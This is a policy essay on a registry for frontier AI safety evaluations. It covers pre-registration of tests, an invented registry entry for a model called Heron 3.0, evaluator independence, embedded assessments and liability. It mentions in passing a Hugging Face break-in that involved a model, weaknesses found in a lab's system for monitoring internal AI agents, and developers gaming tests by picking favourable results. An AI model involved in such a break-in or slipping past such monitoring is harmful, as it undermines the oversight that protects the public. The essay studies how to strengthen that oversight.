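*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed plan for a national registry of frontier models. Developers would register each model before releasing it, giving details such as its size, training data, security and intended uses, and would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. They would also submit the methods and results of any evaluations they had run, including results for individual questions where possible. McKernon and colleagues thought evaluation methods were too immature to require particular tests, but would require them once better methods exist.

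If a registry required developers to report every safety test they ran, a developer could report less and still comply fully by testing less. A drug company that must publish everything it learns about side effects has the same incentive to study them less. Laws such as SB 53 reduce the problem by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks, but they let developers choose the tests.

The registry would be almost entirely confidential. The public could look up whether a developer had registered a model, and the developer could display a logo showing that it had. The logo seems a mistake. McKernon and colleagues themselves warn of "safety-washing", in which the public believes that a model is safe although the tests were weak. A logo that requires no particular test could mislead people in the same way, as TRUSTe's privacy seal did.

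#### Models that never go on sale

A registry that adds models only when they go on sale would miss models that developers use internally, including some of those behind the Hugging Face break-in. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers disclose the abilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internally used models. For example, a developer would state how long its models work without human steering and what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

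The public would see summaries, while regulators and trusted outsiders would get the details. SB 53 doesn't specify what developers must reveal about their own use of the models in their quarterly summaries to California.

### Entering a test before running it

Neither a pass list nor an archive shows whether a developer chose its evidence after seeing the results. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 hacking tasks on average, and its score varies by about five tasks from run to run by chance. A developer that runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score will report about 44 on average. If its danger threshold is 50, the model will appear safely below it. If the developer had first registered a plan to run the test five times and report the average, readers could see that its report did not match the plan.

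*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this idea to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Before deciding on release, the developer would register the harms it will test for, how it will choose the attacks, how rare a failure the test could detect, and which results would lead to which decision. Registering the detectable rate is particularly useful because readers can see from the start what a small test could miss.

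*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that designers publish a plan, including their rules for choosing tasks, before they build the test. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning evaluations, includes a step for filing the plan in a time-stamped repository. These proposals would let readers check more, but somebody still has to compare the plan with the published result. Medical journals often failed to do this for trials, even though the registries were public.

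Registration is also easier to fake for AI than for drugs. A drug trial takes months and involves hospitals and patients, so researchers would struggle to run one secretly before registering it. An AI developer can run 100 tasks overnight, pick a test that suits its model and register it the next morning. The time stamp would be genuine, but it would not show that the developer chose the test before seeing the results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies keep unseen test questions under controlled access, which would remove most of the advantage of running tests secretly first.

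Developers could also comply only on paper by registering vague plans. A developer could promise to test "cyber abilities" by "appropriate methods" and decide later what that meant. A registrar could prevent this by rejecting any entry that lacks a numerical threshold.

Heart trials produced fewer favourable results after prospective registration began, although other changes at the time probably explain some of the fall. This gives some reason to expect that AI developers would report less flattering safety results if they registered their evaluations in advance. Whether their models would also become safer is conjecture.

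### One entry, field by field

The following entry is invented. Larkfield, a developer, plans to release a model called Heron 3.0.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model tested | Heron 3.0, with customers' standard tools and with safeguards switched off |
| Threat | An inexperienced criminal breaks into a water company's network |
| Test | 100 tasks, drawn at random from an outside body's private bank of 600 |
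| Effort | Five working days to adapt the tools, then one attempt per task |
| Evaluator | Assigned by the registry and paid from a common fund |
| Threshold | 50 tasks solved; at or above this, Larkfield adds safeguards before release |
| Registered | 2 March; result due 1 April |
| Result, 20 March | 38 solved (margin of error 28 to 49) |
| Release | 25 March |
| Update, 8 June | Heron 3.1 handles longer tasks; Larkfield calls the change minor and plans no test |
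| Random re-test, 15 July | New evaluator, 100 new tasks, same effort: 57 solved (46 to 68) |
| Status | Disputed; Larkfield must add safeguards or submit more evidence by 14 August |

Readers need the threat field to know what the score is supposed to be evidence of. Someone who knows water systems can judge whether the tasks resemble a real attack. Without the effort field, readers could not tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a rushed test.

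Larkfield could have set its threshold at 70, and the registry would have accepted it. The threshold would at least have been public before the result, so critics could have objected before the decision was made. The model's score of 38 is below the threshold, but the margin of error extends to 49. A cautious registrar might require a larger test whenever the margin comes that close to the threshold.

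The July result does not prove that Heron 3.1 is above the threshold, because its range also extends below 50. But if the two sets of tasks were equally hard and nothing else had changed, a gap of 19 tasks would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. Either the update made the model more capable or the second evaluator was better at drawing out its abilities.

Running the original Heron 3.0 on the July tasks, with the second evaluator's methods, would help separate these explanations. If it solves about 40, the update is the likely cause. If it solves about 55, the March test missed much of the model's ability, and Larkfield based its release decision on weak evidence. This comparison is possible only if developers have to keep old versions available for testing.

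The weakest point in the entry is its description of the update as "minor", because Larkfield chose that word itself. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Under that rule, Larkfield would have had to report a new result by 18 June, ten days after the update, even if the update was minor.

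A pass list would have shown only that Heron 3 had passed, perhaps until July. An archive would have held a thorough report on the March test, but readers could not have known whether Larkfield chose the threshold before or after seeing the score.

### Which design choices have evidence behind them

Some of the rules in Larkfield's entry have been tested in other industries, but none on a registry for frontier AI.

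| Choice | Suggested rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning and paying evaluators | The registry assigns them and pays from a common fund | Evidence: in Gujarat's randomised experiment, false audit readings fell by about 80 per cent |
| Random re-tests | Re-test a random share of entries each year, plus suspicious ones | Evidence: part of the Gujarat reform, though nobody measured its separate effect |
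| Missing results | Show every overdue result automatically | Partial: trial registries let outsiders count missing results, but many stayed missing |
| Pass mark or graded results | Publish the score and margin of error beside the threshold | Partial: products bunch at a pass mark, but buyers may ignore finer grades |
| Reason to join | Make an entry a legal duty or a condition of public purchasing | Partial: American hospitals adopted record software faster when payments depended on it |
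| Versions and updates | Tie each result to one version; add a dated line for each change | Conjecture: hospitals altered certified software after buying it, which shows the problem but not the cure |
| Delisting | Mark false or overdue entries, but keep them visible | Conjecture: Energy Star names disqualified models, but no study has isolated the effect |

Removing a refrigerator from a certification registry penalizes its maker, who wants the listing, but removing an AI model's entry could deprive the public of a warning about it. If the developer has published the model's weights, people will keep using it whatever the registrar does. Developers should face penalties for false or missing entries, but not for poor scores they report honestly. Otherwise they would still have a reason to prefer weak tests.

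#### Finding evaluators to assign

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. This overlooks government testers such as UK AISI, though they also depend on developers for early access. The clearinghouse would accredit evaluators and provide funding, which would fit the Gujarat model of central assignment and payment.

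Drawing lots works only if the pool contains enough independent evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that it doesn't. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, has called for evaluators that are "meaningfully independent" of AI companies. Bak-Coleman points out that many of its members share staff, advisers and funders, and that some of their leaders came from AI companies. Much of their money comes from donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic AI risk.

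These ties weaken the benefit of random assignment, because choosing at random among twelve organisations with similar funders is less of a check than choosing among rival audit firms. They do not show that any particular finding is wrong, and METR has published sharp criticism of developers. Universities, government laboratories and commercial testers could widen the pool of evaluators if the fund paid them enough to build the expertise.

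An assigned evaluator also needs access to what it is evaluating. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with access similar to its staff's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early attempts. In March, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

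The heads of both companies have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want these assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The evaluator would control the text. The developer could remove only sensitive information, and the evaluator would state whether the removals affected the conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board and, if the board failed to act, to the government.

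A registry could list these reports beside the test scores and show whether the developer had carried out each recommendation. This would cover monitoring and internal use, which a score on 100 tasks cannot. But an evaluator who shares an office with a developer's staff for years may come to see things their way. Rotating evaluators would help. Gujarat's three-year limit had the same purpose, but the old audits were still dishonest.

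#### Who would act on an entry

Publication by itself seems to have done little so far. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, universities and independent testers, published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 179 findings of significant risk in particular models or developers. For 154 of these (86 per cent), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard, that it credited to the finding. The researchers could trace 40 of a wider set of 211 findings into policy, and only one led to binding action.

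The study shows that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company has fixed a problem. Companies may have fixed some of the remaining 86 per cent without announcing it. A registry could require developers to reply to each finding by a set date and publish any missed deadlines. That would make the record clearer, but whether it would lead to more fixes is conjecture.

McKernon and colleagues propose that businesses do much of the enforcement. A company that used a qualifying model would have to check that the developer had registered it, and could be fined for not checking. Developers who failed to register would face fines based on their annual turnover, but the main pressure on them would be the threat of losing customers.

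Government buyers could start sooner by refusing to purchase models with overdue results, but they should not demand a particular score. Greenway's customers would have lost federal money if its health-record software had failed certification, which gave them a reason not to complain. A government department that depends on a model would have a similar reason not to complain if a bad score forced it to stop using the model.

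Insurers are often suggested as another source of pressure. They could use a developer's missed deadlines or ignored findings more easily than its safety scores, which no one can yet convert into expected losses. Regulators have the clearest power to act and could use a bad re-test as grounds for an inspection.

### Objections to a public registry

#### Dangerous details

A registry of tests for biological weapons might help somebody make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave out sensitive details, give them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publish that body's statement about them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a public record of failures by AI agents, similarly includes short excerpts as evidence but no new attack code. It also gives each record a confidence level and keeps a history of corrections.

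Omissions from a registry can also reveal dangerous information. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, warns that obvious gaps could point novices towards dangerous research, and that a registered test with no published result might itself be a hint. Registrars could make all biological entries look alike by giving each the same broad title, a due date and a statement from the independent body. This would hide which tests had alarming results, but it would also tell the public less. The registry could publish Larkfield's score of 57 without the tasks or methods, but criminals could still use the score to choose which model to try. Delaying publication of the score briefly while the developer adds safeguards would be reasonable if the registrar set the length of the delay.

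#### Trade secrets

Developers worry that disclosures will reveal their methods or plans. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues accept that if a developer is known to have moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals could speed up. They would share this information only with regulators or with outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. McKernon and colleagues would not collect detailed information on hardware at all.

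Larkfield's entry reveals almost nothing about how Larkfield built its model. Reports on a company's internal research are harder cases, because the evidence itself may be secret. A registry could not prevent redactions like those Anthropic made to METR's review of its AI research, but it could record how much the evaluator thought the missing material mattered.

#### Freezing immature methods

Singer and colleagues warn in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53, that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies. A compulsory test could soon become obsolete, and developers would still optimise for it. Europe did not replace its crowded A+++ scale for refrigerators until 2021, and AI tests go out of date much faster.

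A prospective registry avoids some of this by fixing the questions developers must answer rather than the test. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes something similar for Europe, a public classification that would show how each developer defines "safe", what it counts as a conclusive test and when it stops testing, without dictating any of these choices.

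But a registry's format also affects which evaluations developers choose. If the main field is a percentage of tasks solved, developers will favour tests that produce percentages over human uplift studies and embedded assessments. The registry should therefore accept results described in words, and its rules should expire unless officials renew them.

#### The burden on small developers

If an outside test cost $300,000, it would take 0.06 per cent of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales and 30 per cent for one with $1 million. Small developers of health-record software also faced disproportionate costs.

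Few small firms train frontier models today, so a threshold based on computing power or ability would exempt most small firms. It would also exempt a small firm with a specialised but dangerous biology model, so McKernon and colleagues would consider high-risk fields separately. They would also let developers register similar models as a family. A common fund, with larger companies contributing more, could pay for the tests, but small firms would still have to spend staff time on each entry.

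#### False reassurance

The hardest objection to answer is that people may treat an entry as approval even if the registrar says it isn't. Some refrigerator buyers, for example, rely on the Energy Star mark without comparing running costs. A long row of results below the threshold makes an AI system look safe even if the tests were poor.

A registrar could avoid logos and overall grades, and list the rarest failure the test could have detected next to each result. *The Agent Incident Registry* does not support rankings of companies, because public reports do not show how much people use each system, so a company with many recorded failures may just have more users. These precautions would probably help careful readers more than casual ones, and no study has tested them on AI evaluations.

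### Reporting privately, or relying on the courts

Some researchers would send most safety information to a regulator instead of the public. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose that developers tell the government about their current and planned training runs. They would also report test results, accidents, near misses and safeguards to vetted experts and other developers. Only developers that contributed would receive the others' reports, so a company would benefit from joining, for example by getting early warning of an attack that had worked on a rival's model.

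Companies may be more candid if they report privately to officials, who could also see details that should not be made public. Evidence from pollution audits in Gujarat also supports private reporting. Auditors there reported to a regulator rather than to shoppers, and factories became cleaner because the regulator could cut off their electricity.

The drawback is that the public must trust the regulator. In August the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The benchmark is classified. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. The paper recommends that federally funded research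 centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the models.

Federal agencies soon faced a lawsuit and criticism that they had revealed very little about the testing (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, September 2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were informally reporting to a White House office. Neither report shows that officials changed a result. But Kolt and colleagues list independence among the qualities a government recipient needs, and outsiders cannot check for independence when the results are secret.

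A public registry lets people check the regulator as well as the developers. Researchers could show that the FDA was not enforcing its deadlines for reporting trial results because they could count the missing results themselves. A sensible registry would publicly list each test, its due date, its outcome and the evaluator's view of its limits, while the tasks, methods and commercially sensitive evidence would go to the regulator. The full design is conjecture, although evidence from medicine and pollution control supports parts of it.

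Another alternative is to make developers liable for the harm their models cause. They would then have a reason to find dangers themselves, and officials would not need to decide which tests matter. Developers know their models best, so this could work better than a form designed by outsiders. Liability could also reach conduct that no registry covers, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may do.

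The threat of liability is weaker for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and its developer is worth $5 billion. The expected harm is $50 million, but the developer's expected loss is only $5 million because it can't lose more than it is worth. It has no financial reason to spend $20 million on removing the risk, although society would gain if it did. Victims must also prove which model caused the harm and that the developer was at fault.

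A registry could make lawsuits easier, because a court could compare Larkfield's published threshold and July re-test with what Larkfield did next. Larkfield's lawyers would therefore want fewer and vaguer entries. Legislators could reduce that incentive by giving some legal credit for complete, honest entries and imposing heavier penalties for missing or false ones. California's SB 813 is a small step in this direction because it lets courts consider voluntary audits.
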